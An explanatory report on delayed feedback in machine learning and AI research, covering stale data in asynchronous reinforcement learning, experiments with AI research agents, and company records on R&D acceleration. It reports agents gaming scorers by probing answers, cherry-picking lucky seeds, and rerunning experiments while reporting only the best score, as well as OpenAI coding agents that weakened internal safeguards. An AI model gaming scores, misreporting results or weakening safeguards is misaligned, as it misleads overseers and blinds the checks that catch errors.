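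Suppose a learner makes 10,000 decisions and the feedback on each arrives 99 decisions late. In the adversarial case, the delay raises regret from about 100 to about 1,000. In the random case, where one option succeeds 60% of the time and the other 50%, the delay adds at most about 10. *Online Learning with Local Permutations and Delayed Feedback* (2017) gives the same contrast for gradient descent, with regret of order √(*dn*) against an adversary and √*n* + *d* on random data, where *d* is the delay and *n* is the number of decisions.

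If the learner decides ten times as fast over the same period and results take as long as before, *n* and *d* both grow about tenfold. Against an adversary, average regret per decision stays at 0.1 and total regret grows tenfold, so the learner learns nothing useful from the extra decisions. In the random case, average regret falls from about 0.011 to 0.004.

AI research probably contains both kinds of problem. A bug fix that works today will probably still work when the evidence arrives, so the only harm from delay is the mistakes made while waiting. The best training recipe, however, may change from one model generation to the next. If it changes faster than results arrive, the results will be out of date by the time researchers get them. This can happen without an adversary, although only bad luck would make the timing of the changes as harmful as an adversary would make it.

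### Language models that learn from old answers

Companies now use reinforcement learning to teach language models to solve math problems, write code and use software tools. The model writes several answers to each problem, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Writing the answers often takes longer than updating the model, and some answers are far longer than others. In a synchronous system, the next update can't start until the slowest answer in the batch is finished. An asynchronous system generates answers and updates the model at the same time, so some of its training data comes from older versions of the model.

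In *AReaL*, Fu, Gao and colleagues (2025) built an asynchronous system with a cap on staleness. According to *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026), AReaL enforces the cap by limiting how fast it starts new answers. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, training time fell from 41.0 to 14.8 hours, a 2.77-fold speedup, and the score on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, was 42.2% compared with 42.0%. The speedup was smaller for a 32-billion-parameter model trained on code, whose training time fell from 51.1 to 31.1 hours, with a score of 61.0% compared with 61.2%.

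Those results required a correction for old data. The training method, PPO, limits how far an update can move the model from a reference version, which is ordinarily the version that generated the answers. When the answers are old, this limit keeps the model close to an outdated version. AReaL instead uses a recent version as the reference and accounts for the age of the answers separately. The table shows AIME scores for the smallest model with and without this change.

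| Staleness cap | Speed (thousand tokens per second) | Score without correction | Score with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (synchronous) | 129 | 42.0 | – |
| 1 | 269 | 41.8 | 42.1 |
| 2 | 357 | 40.0 | 41.8 |
| 4 | 357 | 23.3 | 42.2 |
| 8 | 372 | 35.7 | 41.0 |
| 16 | 382 | 35.8 | 38.7 |
| No cap | 397 | 34.0 | 36.9 |

The model scored 29.3 before this training, so the uncorrected run with a cap of 4 made it worse. That run also scored lowest on three other mathematics tests, but its poor results may be due to chance, since larger caps did less harm. With the correction, caps of up to 8 lowered the score by at most one point.

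Nearly all the extra speed came from the first two steps of staleness. Removing the cap made training only 11% faster than a cap of 2 and lowered the score by about five points, even with the correction. A little staleness eliminates most of the time machines spend waiting for the slowest answers, so allowing more adds little speed.

### Why training collapses

In *GAC* (2026), Xu, Su and colleagues trained a small model on mathematics at several levels of staleness, without any special correction. The synchronous run was stable. Training collapsed around update 220 when the answers were 8 updates old, around update 150 when they were 16 updates old, and around update 130 when they were 32 updates old. None of the collapsed runs recovered.

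In synchronous training, the directions of successive gradients are almost unrelated. In the stale runs, successive gradients became sharply more similar before each collapse, starting about 40 updates ahead at a staleness of 8 and about 70 updates ahead at 16. Xu and colleagues explain this as overshoot, in which several updates in a row push the model the same way because the old answers don't yet reflect the earlier pushes. Beer game players make the same mistake when they reorder before their first order arrives.

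Correcting for old answers can also shrink the sample of useful data. Engineers often weight each old answer by the probability that the current model would write it, divided by the probability that the old model would. On average, this removes the bias exactly. But an answer's weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens, or pieces of words. If the current model is 1% more likely than the old one to choose each token in a 1,000-token answer, the answer gets a weight of about 21,000.

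A few answers can then dominate the update. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, measure this with the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. If one answer in a batch of 100 has a weight of 100 and the rest have a weight of 1, the batch is equivalent to only about 4 equally weighted answers. In their experiments, the effective sample size fell shortly before collapse.

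These explanations are compatible, since stale data can make updates both repetitive and noisy. Xu and colleagues have fairly good evidence that repetition helps cause the collapse, because training became stable when they suppressed the repetition.

### Which remedies worked

Smaller steps worked well when researchers applied them selectively. Xu and colleagues' method shrinks only the part of an update that points along the previous one, and skips the update if the two are too closely aligned. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on answers 16 updates old averaged 47.0% on seven mathematics tests with no remedy, 49.7% with the better of two earlier remedies, and 54.0% with this method. Synchronous training reached 54.4%.

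Huang and colleagues instead lower the learning rate for the whole update, in proportion to the square root of the effective sample size. In the example above, this would cut the rate to about a fifth of its original value. They also adjust the baseline they compare each score with, which reduces noise further. With both changes, training remained stable even when answers were 128 updates old, so having many pending results need not be dangerous if each one changes the model only a little.

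They saved the most processor time at a much lower staleness. With a staleness limit of 2, a model trained to solve mathematics problems over several rounds of using software tools scored 27.8% on the 2025 AIME after 169 processor-hours, while synchronous training scored 26.7% after 420. On simpler tasks, they found no further gain in speed beyond a staleness of 10.

Reweighting usually helps, but it needs limits. Huang and colleagues found that cutting off weights above 8 delayed collapse longer than other simple limits did, but did not prevent it. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses a gentler limit that scales down the weights for a problem's group of answers only if their average weight exceeds a cap.

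The weights also don't correct out-of-date judgements of individual steps. Suppose an old version of the model made a promising first step in a proof and then botched the rest. The final score makes the first step look bad, although the current model might have finished the proof. In *COPC*, Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) correct both the weights and these judgements. Their method averaged 50.3% on five mathematics tests and 44.6% on seven search tests, against 48.3% and 41.8% for the best earlier asynchronous method they tried. Without the correction to the judgements, it scored 48.1% and 40.8%. The full method remained stable with answers up to 64 updates old, and synchronous PPO took about 1.7 times as long per update.

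Hu and colleagues also found that the two corrections interfere with each other. Loosening the other correction improved results when the limit on the weights was strict, but worsened them when the limit was loose. A laboratory that applied every remedy at full strength might therefore do worse than one that balanced them.

The crudest remedy is to discard old answers. Long answers take longer to write and so tend to be the stalest, and *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) warns that discarding them can shift training towards shorter and easier examples. It distinguishes staleness that builds up while the model writes an answer from staleness that builds up while the answer waits to be used. Its method rejects answers based on their effective staleness and how many others are waiting. *Stale but Stable* (2026) keeps the stalest data but puts a tighter limit on how much the model can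 change in response to it, without changing how the rest of the batch is treated.

Capping staleness is probably the best first step, because it reduces speed only slightly and lessens the need for the other remedies. *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline* used an unmodified training method when staleness was low. But most of these experiments trained fairly small models on problems with checkable answers, and Xu and colleagues have not yet tested their method on models that use tools.

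### Gradient updates and research decisions

These remedies work partly because software can track the exact age of each answer. AReaL can block a new answer from starting because it can count the updates that will pass before the answer is used for training. A laboratory often can't tell how long a decision's effect will take to appear, especially if it appears only in public use. The laboratory could at least record which results were available when it made each decision.

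The delays in these experiments are also short enough for researchers to see many collapses and try again. Xu and colleagues' uncorrected runs collapsed after about 4 to 28 times the delay. If research decisions behaved the same way with a delay of 12 weeks, a collapse would take between one and six years. A laboratory would have plenty of time to notice trouble but very few chances to compare remedies.

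Feedback in these experiments is late but mostly accurate. A program that checks a mathematics answer against the known solution gives the right score whether the answer is fresh or stale. In AI research, however, a fast proxy can favour a change that does harm at full scale. A staleness cap doesn't prevent this, because the proxy's score can be misleading even when it is new.

The last difference is that a gradient update is a list of numbers, so software can make it 41 times smaller, remove the part that repeats the previous update, or give it less weight. But many research decisions are all or nothing. Reweighting is even harder to apply to research decisions, because it requires the probability that the current model would have written an older model's answer, and nobody can calculate the probability that the current research team would have chosen an earlier experiment.

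The warning sign that Xu and colleagues found may be easier to apply to research decisions. Some of these decisions, such as changes to the share of code in the training data, have a size and a direction. A laboratory could check whether successive changes keep going in the same direction while the results of earlier ones are still pending. A run of such changes wouldn't prove that the laboratory was overshooting, since the target might be far away, but it would be a reason to make the next change smaller.

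## Experiments with AI research agents

Gradient updates follow a fixed rule, so engineers can shrink or block them when feedback is late. A research agent has more freedom because it chooses what to try, decides whether a result is good enough, and can give up on an idea. In several recent experiments, agents worked this way for hours or days, guided by quick scores. Researchers then compared the results with slower checks, such as a larger model or human experts' judgement.

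### A loop with almost no delay

Andrej Karpathy's program *autoresearch* (2026) has the shortest feedback loop. An AI agent edits a single file that defines a small language model's design and training procedure. The agent trains the model for exactly five minutes, then checks how well the model predicts text it has not seen. If the score has improved, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise, it undoes the change. It can run about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 overnight, on one processor. No earlier decision is still awaiting feedback when the agent makes the next one, because it builds on a change only after seeing its score.

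If the goal is the best model that this processor can train in five minutes, a five-minute run tests each decision directly. The run is only a proxy for longer training or training on other hardware. A small model gets through more text in five minutes than a large one, for example, so the loop may select a model that would be too small for a day of training. The agent also can't change the training data or the scoring program, so its experiments don't test whether either is any good. And a score for predicting text doesn't measure how a model will respond to a harmful request.

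The loop can keep useless changes that look like improvements by chance. According to VibeCodeHQ, an unofficial website, Karpathy's agent kept 15 changes from 83 runs. If one in twenty useless changes looked like an improvement, three or four of those 15 would be useless. Rerunning the kept changes a few times would probably expose most of the useless ones, and each run takes only five minutes.

### Supervising stronger models with weaker ones

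The agents in Anthropic's April 2026 project, which scored 97% where two human researchers had scored 23%, got feedback somewhat more slowly. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave them a problem in which a weak model labels examples and a stronger model learns from those labels, including the wrong ones. A method scores 0% if the stronger model does no better than the weak one, and 100% if it does as well as it would have with correct labels. The two models had 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, small enough that each training run took less than two hours. On the main dataset, the models had to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred.

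In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), human researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, each in its own workspace, and shared findings and code. They sent their models' predictions to a remote server, which returned a score as often as they asked. Each agent began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as reweighting the training data. In a run without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached almost three times the human score. A fixed workflow also hurt their results, because it pushed them into full training runs before they had tested the assumption behind an idea. Without that workflow, they first designed experiments that needed little compute.

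Unlimited scoring also gave the agents ways to cheat. An agent could work out the correct answer by changing one prediction and seeing whether the score rose. One agent trained models from many random starting points, picked the one that scored best by chance and used it to train the next generation. A cap on submissions stopped this only when it was very tight, at around ten over hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic says it disqualified the entries it caught, and Wen and colleagues recommend testing such methods on entirely new datasets.

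The researchers tested two of the methods on mathematics and code. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still about twice the human result. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the model worse on code. That method relied heavily on the stronger model's guesses before training, which were much less accurate for code.

### From small models to large ones

The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a publicly released Anthropic model, using the company's production systems. It improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes this as a test of the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues, in their more detailed account, identify it as a different method, which had scored 0.78 on the small models. Neither account includes production-scale results for the method that scored 0.97.

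The method that failed used the stronger model's preferences to correct the teacher's labels. In Sonnet 4's base model, the measured preferences were too weak to correct much. Wen and colleagues suspect that they measured them badly, since they asked only for a one-letter choice between two answers and never let the model reason first. The result shows that a method can close most of the gap on small models and bring no measurable gain on a large one, but a single failure with an uncertain cause can't show how often small-scale results fail at large scale.

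Small tests can also make good ideas look bad. Wen and colleagues note that ideas involving reinforcement learning mostly failed on their small models but might work on more capable ones. Discarding a good idea may be harder to correct than keeping a useless change, which the large training run eventually exposes. Nobody tries a discarded idea at large scale, so the agent never gets feedback on the decision to discard it.

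A later project had more success with larger models. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents train small models to correct ten faults, including deception, leaking private information and agreeing with whatever the user believes. Five agents worked on each fault, and each training run took about 30 minutes. Each method was scored on three to five tests and got zero unless it improved all of them. For all ten faults, the model trained with the best method beat the untrained model on a separate test hidden from the agents, and the gains held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. When the agents worked towards only one test, the results didn't generalise.

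A fast proxy therefore seems more reliable if it consists of several different tests. But the original models had only about 2 to 7 billion parameters, so even the larger ones were small by the standards of the leading companies.

Agents can sometimes skip the small model. Anthropic also had Claude Sonnet 5 work directly on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, before that model had received most of its safety training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, while the released Opus 4.8 had closed 72%. The winning solution used just over 2,000 training examples. Fixes this small can get feedback from the full-sized model within days, but a change to the model's initial training data would still have to wait for a large training run. Anthropic did not test whether the improvement would last through extensive further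 training on other tasks, so even for small fixes, some of the feedback comes later.

### Six days on an unpublished question

All of these agents had a score to improve, but much research doesn't have one. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran what they call a shadow evaluation. They gave agents the central questions of two papers submitted to a conference but not yet published, then asked each paper's authors to grade the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model built for tables of data is given data that doesn't fit its assumptions.

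For each question, a Claude Opus 4.8 agent had five days, later extended to six, $3,000 for its own use of the model, and a separate budget for experiments. The agents did nearly all the engineering unaided, including hundreds of experiments. The human authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration and three methods. It saw some positive results from the first method, ignored the other two, and stopped exploring after five hours. The other agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours. With more than 100 hours left, it decided to argue that no detector of the intended kind could work, and it never revised that plan. Both agents ended with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

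The agents often rejected reasonable ideas, many of which the human authors said resembled their own early approaches. The agents had tested these ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets, and such tests easily miss a real effect. If a test detects a real effect only 30% of the time, an agent that tries three good ideas once each will reject all three about a third of the time. The agents also tended to start with their most ambitious idea, so each early rejection left them with a weaker one.

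The agents could get feedback on their papers early enough to act on it, because they could ask another AI system for a review at any time. In fifteen rounds of revision, this reviewer never recommended acceptance. Its reviews already listed many of the faults that the human experts considered most serious, mixed in with minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but did not change the premise of their research. Neither agent started again, although each could have given the question to a fresh copy of itself that knew nothing of the failed attempts. Faster feedback would probably not have helped, because the reviews had almost no effect on the agents' choice of approach.

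When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model managed its time differently but got much the same result. It spent the full $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, leaving little for a larger test of the one it chose. *InnovatorBench* (Wu et al., 2026) also found impatience and poor resource management in earlier models, which needed more than 11 hours to reach their best results.

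Two questions are a small sample, and the human graders knew that an AI system had written the papers. The agents also had to submit something, which may have led them to write up negative results instead of admitting they had no answer. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Still, the agents' own reviewers also rejected the drafts, so human prejudice alone is unlikely to explain the low grades.

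### How fast reruns turn noise into progress

In Epoch AI's InnovationEval, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), agents worked on an open-ended problem with a measurable answer. They had to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the researchers' paper, had no internet access, and received 3,000 processor-hours each. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it slowed training, and with equal training time it achieved only 15%. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

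Both agents, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, overstated their results. When they got stuck, they repeated nearly identical training runs and reported the best score, though their transcripts show they knew this would inflate it. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol didn't mention them.

This false gain grows with the number of tries. Suppose a useless change leaves the true score at 50, and chance moves each run's measured score by a standard deviation of one point. The best of 10 runs will average about 51.5, and the best of 100 about 52.5. Even an honest agent that works ten times as fast can therefore report a larger improvement without having found anything. Chen and colleagues point out that their best scores are biased upwards, because each is the highest of roughly 150 attempts. In the same project, Anthropic (2026) excluded 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs for cheating,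 and some of those agents had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

An independent test at the end removes most of this bias, as long as the agent can't see the result and try again. But by then the agent may have built dozens of later changes on a change that scored well by luck, as in the opening example of the code in the training data.

InnovationEval may understate what the best agents can do. Kirgis and colleagues report that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. Newer models also did better. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score but still fell short of the original result, even though the human paper was probably in its training data. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out are both bottlenecks. In November 2026, Radar Digital's *FrontierML* reported that five models missed the target on another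 set of 25 machine-learning research problems, with 12 hours for each.

### What running the code made possible

*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week experiment by Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues in which agents were much better at correcting claims. The agents belonged to 35 laboratories and published 936 studies on a shared server, with their code and data. People supplied the hardware, budgets and topics but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. Of the 62 agents in the first laboratory, 20 openly corrected mistakes in their own claims before publishing the studies. They did so 32 times in all, often within hours. Nobody knows how many claims needed correcting, so this doesn't measure how reliable the agents were. But it shows that some agents will retract a result when they can check it quickly and get as much credit for a negative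 finding as for a positive one.

The agents could check results quickly because most of the experiments used language models with at most 14 billion parameters. They also kept a record that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the files they came from. An agent that doubted a result could rerun the code or recalculate the number instead of having to judge whether the text sounded plausible.

Reviewers that read only the text did badly by comparison. In the agents' own journal, they found the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. The corrected versions disclosed the limitation, and the reviewers couldn't tell an admitted weakness from a hidden one. One agent turned 276 criticisms from reviewers into programs and ran them on the original data. Of the 156 criticisms that reviewers had called major, 77 overturned the study's main conclusion,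 as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. An editor would have needed to run the code to know which major criticisms to act on.

On another occasion, the reviewers stopped working because their credit had run out, and the agent editing the journal read the code of three waiting submissions. Within 15 minutes it found a serious problem in each, including a program that replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. Less than two minutes after the editor posted a warning, another agent checked its submission, found that answers had leaked into the test, and withdrew the submission. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, which was not significantly better than chance.

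Faster checking helped less with interpreting results. Of 552 summaries that reported no significant effect, 68% treated this as proof that there was no effect, much as the agent in the shadow evaluation concluded that no detector could exist. Agents once plotted thousands of errors from an overloaded service as a "collapse" of self-improvement. Many of the agents ran on the same few model families, so they overlooked the same things.

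Running code can confirm that a claim follows from an experiment, but not that it will hold for a model a hundred times larger. Many AI research systems don't release enough material for others to make even the first check. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems and found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or detailed records needed to repeat a run.

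### Swings without delay

In two studies of systems that repeatedly revise their own work, results got worse or swung widely. Delay did not cause this in either study, though a feedback loop with a long delay might behave the same way.

CLAI's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), from a group at Massachusetts General Hospital, describes an AI system that repeatedly rewrote its own instructions for detecting symptoms in medical records. The system's sensitivity, the share of true cases it detected, swung between 1.0 and 0.0 from one version to the next. The swings were mildest for shortness of breath, which was present in 23% of cases, and worst for long COVID brain fog, present in 3%. For brain fog, the system at one point reached 95% accuracy without detecting a single true case, when answering "no" every time would have scored 97%.

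Feedback was prompt because each new version could respond to the results of the previous one. Noise probably explains why the problem was worse for rare symptoms. If three of 100 test records describe the symptom, each of those three changes the sensitivity by 33 percentage points. Over-correction made the swings larger. CLAI added a second agent to supervise the first, and when the system became too cautious, the supervisor pushed it too far in the other direction. Without delay, swings in the stepwise feedback loop grow only if each decision corrects by more than twice the reported error, but a supervisor that reacts strongly to a noisy measurement can easily do this.

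The remedy that worked was to stop steering and have another agent choose the best version after all the revisions were finished. With this change, the system beat word lists written by experts by 331% for mental fog and 7% for chest pain. AI developers have the same advantage when they keep old models, because they can go back to them. But picking the best of many noisy scores favours lucky versions, so the chosen version needs a final test on fresh data.

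The other study is Liu and Meng's work on language models that revise their own answers. Let *p* be the share of answers that are right, *c* the share of wrong answers that a round repairs, and *s* the share of right answers that it spoils. If *c* and *s* stay the same from round to round, then

*p*(*n*+1) = (1 − *s*) · *p*(*n*) + *c* · (1 − *p*(*n*))

and accuracy approaches *c*/(*c* + *s*), wherever it started. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and each round repairs 30% of its wrong answers. If a round also spoils 5% of the right ones, accuracy drifts down to about 86%. If it spoils only 2%, accuracy rises to about 94%. The distance from the final value is multiplied by 1 − *c* − *s* each round, and since this number always lies between −1 and 1, the swings can never grow. The model gets worse because revision does more harm than good, even though it sees every answer immediately.

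*Correction and Corruption* (2026) independently arrived at the same two rates. *CyberCorrect* (2026) also treats self-correction as a feedback loop, but uses "overshoot" for any correction that damages something that was right. This can happen without a late signal, so a report that an AI system "overshot" is not by itself evidence about delay.

### Varying only the delay

None of the studies described here varies the feedback delay while keeping everything else the same. Karpathy's agent waited five minutes for a result and Anthropic's waited up to two hours, but the agents, models and problems also differed. The beer game experiments with language models come closer, though they test inventory ordering rather than research.

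Researchers could run the missing experiment in *autoresearch* at little expense. The program could hold back each score until the agent had made a further 0, 1, 10 or 30 changes, and the agent would have to decide whether to build on each change before seeing its score. Every agent would get 100 runs and would receive all the outstanding scores before choosing its final model, so the groups would get the same amount of information at different times. The agents should also tune something that can be either too high or too low, such as the learning rate, because otherwise they can't overshoot. Giving half of the agents a list of their changes that are still awaiting scores would test whether they neglect these changes as beer game players neglect orders they have placed but not yet received.

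With 20 agents for each of the four delays, the experiment would need 8,000 five-minute runs, or about 670 processor-hours. Training each of the 80 final models for a day would take another 1,920 processor-hours and show whether the changes chosen in five-minute runs still helped in longer ones. The total is less than the 3,000 processor-hours that Epoch AI gave each model in InnovationEval.

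## Records from AI companies: pace, checking and defects found late

Nobody has yet run an experiment that varies only the delay in feedback, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun to publish records of how they use research agents in their daily work. The records describe the pace of that work in some detail but contain much less about how long the companies wait to learn whether a decision was right. The best evidence on that delay comes from accounts of things that went wrong.

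### Agent hours and experiments at OpenAI

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026). An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent's running time. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked, so their share of all hours rose from less than half to about three quarters in under three months.

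Running time is only a loose guide to the decision rate, because an agent may watch a training run all night without deciding anything, or change a program twenty times in an hour. The number of experiments seems to be a better measure. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per researcher, counting only researchers who ran any, was higher in August 2026 than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. OpenAI notes that its computing power also grew significantly over that period, so agents may account for only part of the increase. An experiment can also be either a new decision or a check on an old one. A laboratory that runs 100 experiments a week may be trying 100 changes once each or 20 changes five times each, and it learns far more about each change in the second case.

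It matters more which decisions have sped up. OpenAI classified its agents' text output by type of work. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January and has grown since, and technical help and the monitoring of training runs have also grown noticeably. High-level planning was still a minimal share. People set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system. Most of the extra decisions therefore seem to be ones that quick tests can settle, so they add little to the number still awaiting results. However, the categories describe the type of work, not how long its effects take to appear. A few lines of code that change how training data is filtered would count as coding, although their effect may not show until the end of a large run.

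OpenAI's agents also completed a larger share of tasks without human intervention. The share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), which cites OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, published in November. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the figures do not show how much of the rise comes from greater ability.

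When people intervene, they give the agent feedback. In the September data, which covered six months and used an earlier method, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Within hours, someone noticed that the agent was going wrong, or at least gave it new directions. As agents manage longer tasks alone, this early check will become rarer unless something replaces it.

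The success rates also miss failures that appear late, which matter most for delayed feedback. For the September analysis, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge outcomes and counted only tasks whose actual outcome it could determine. Suppose 60 of 100 tasks have a known outcome and the agents succeeded at 48 of them. The success rate is 80%, but the rate for all 100 tasks could be anything from 48% to 88%. A change that looks fine today but fails in a large training run three months later would either be missing from the count or be counted as a success.

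Agents may shorten some delays too. Between August and mid-October, OpenAI estimated that they succeeded without help in 79% of cases when monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25% when writing code for running finished models. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports the same contrast and OpenAI's view that people remain central to its research. An agent that spots a failing run at night saves the hours until somebody would have looked at it, but only for faults that show up during the run, such as a crash or a sudden rise in the loss.

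The checking systems are also software, and agents can damage them. In an incident report of 20 October, OpenAI disclosed that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, as EconoTimes also reported. Weakening a safeguard in this way delays the discovery of every error it would have caught.

### Code and review at Anthropic

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. In the third quarter, daily code per engineer was over 45 times the 2024 level, according to an October securities filing reported in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026).

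Suppose an engineer in 2024 spent one hour a day reading colleagues' changes, and everybody's output then grew eightfold. Reading all of it at the same speed would take eight hours a day, or 45 hours if output grew 45-fold. People must therefore be reading faster, reading less of the code or leaving more of it to software. In its June account, Anthropic predicted a bottleneck in human review but did not say how long changes currently wait for review. The company has already seen a similar shift in Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software. In the first weeks, one model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities, and patching them became harder than finding them.

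Anthropic's main response is an automated reviewer, a Claude model that reads every proposed change before it can merge. In a retrospective test, the company found that the reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its public chat service. Skilled engineers had missed these bugs, so catching a third is a real improvement, but it is small compared with the growth in code. If the amount of code grew eightfold and the number of incident-causing bugs per line stayed the same, a reviewer that removed a third of them would still leave more than five times as many as before. To keep the number constant, it would have to catch seven out of eight.

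That calculation is probably too pessimistic. Some of the extra code is for exploratory tools that no customer depends on, and some of it repairs old faults. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The supervising engineer thought this work would have taken a person four years. Many of Anthropic's staff also think that Claude's code has caught up with human code in quality since late 2025. But a retrospective test covers only bugs that somebody eventually found, so it misses undiscovered rework, the errors that were still hidden when Anthropic ran the test.

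Finding the cause of a known failure has become faster. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging option and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that this would normally take two to three days, which is eight to twelve times as long, assuming eight-hour working days.

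Anthropic has also compared some research decisions with their later results. It collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a detour and lost time before the session recovered. Different models saw only the work up to that moment and proposed a next step. Another model, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the human or the AI had chosen better. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the comparisons, and the best model of April 2026 won 64%. Because Anthropic picked moments when the human choice had turned out badly, the test can't show that models decide better than people overall. It also covers only decisions whose effects became clear within a single session.

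One employee said of the days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." A single remark is weak evidence, but someone who has lost track of recent changes will find it hard to account for those whose effects haven't appeared yet.

### An outside estimate of Anthropic's speed

More code does not necessarily mean faster progress. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at the company trying to measure progress itself. They held some fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR, but it provided free use of its models for the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the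 assessment in detail.

The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared the score's growth rate since October 2025 with its growth rate between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
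| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models.

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but thinks other factors probably helped start it in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence for AI's share. The figures concern well-specified tasks, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that it is unclear how far they apply to messier work.

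Readers can't check the most important part of the argument because Anthropic used its right to remove non-public information to withhold a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. The missing material includes intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR published its conclusion that nothing obvious would stop a further acceleration in the coming year, but Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks behind it. METR also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the member's work.

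The assessment is still better than asking staff how much faster they work. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic researchers, the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with AI as without it, and the company suspected this was too high. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey in May for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own past research on how badly people judge such effects.

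Measuring a change of pace takes time too. If new models appear at a steady rate, the statistical error in a measured trend is inversely proportional to the length of the record raised to the power 3/2. After six months, the error would have been about 2.8 times as large as after twelve. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 would have stretched below 1, so the same analysis in April 2026 could not have ruled out an unchanged pace. This assumes that most of the uncertainty comes from the recent trend, which is plausible because the earlier period is longer.

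Anthropic's safety rules depend on such measurements. In a document made public in August 2026, the company said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of 2. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in the private version that the factor might plausibly have exceeded 2, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

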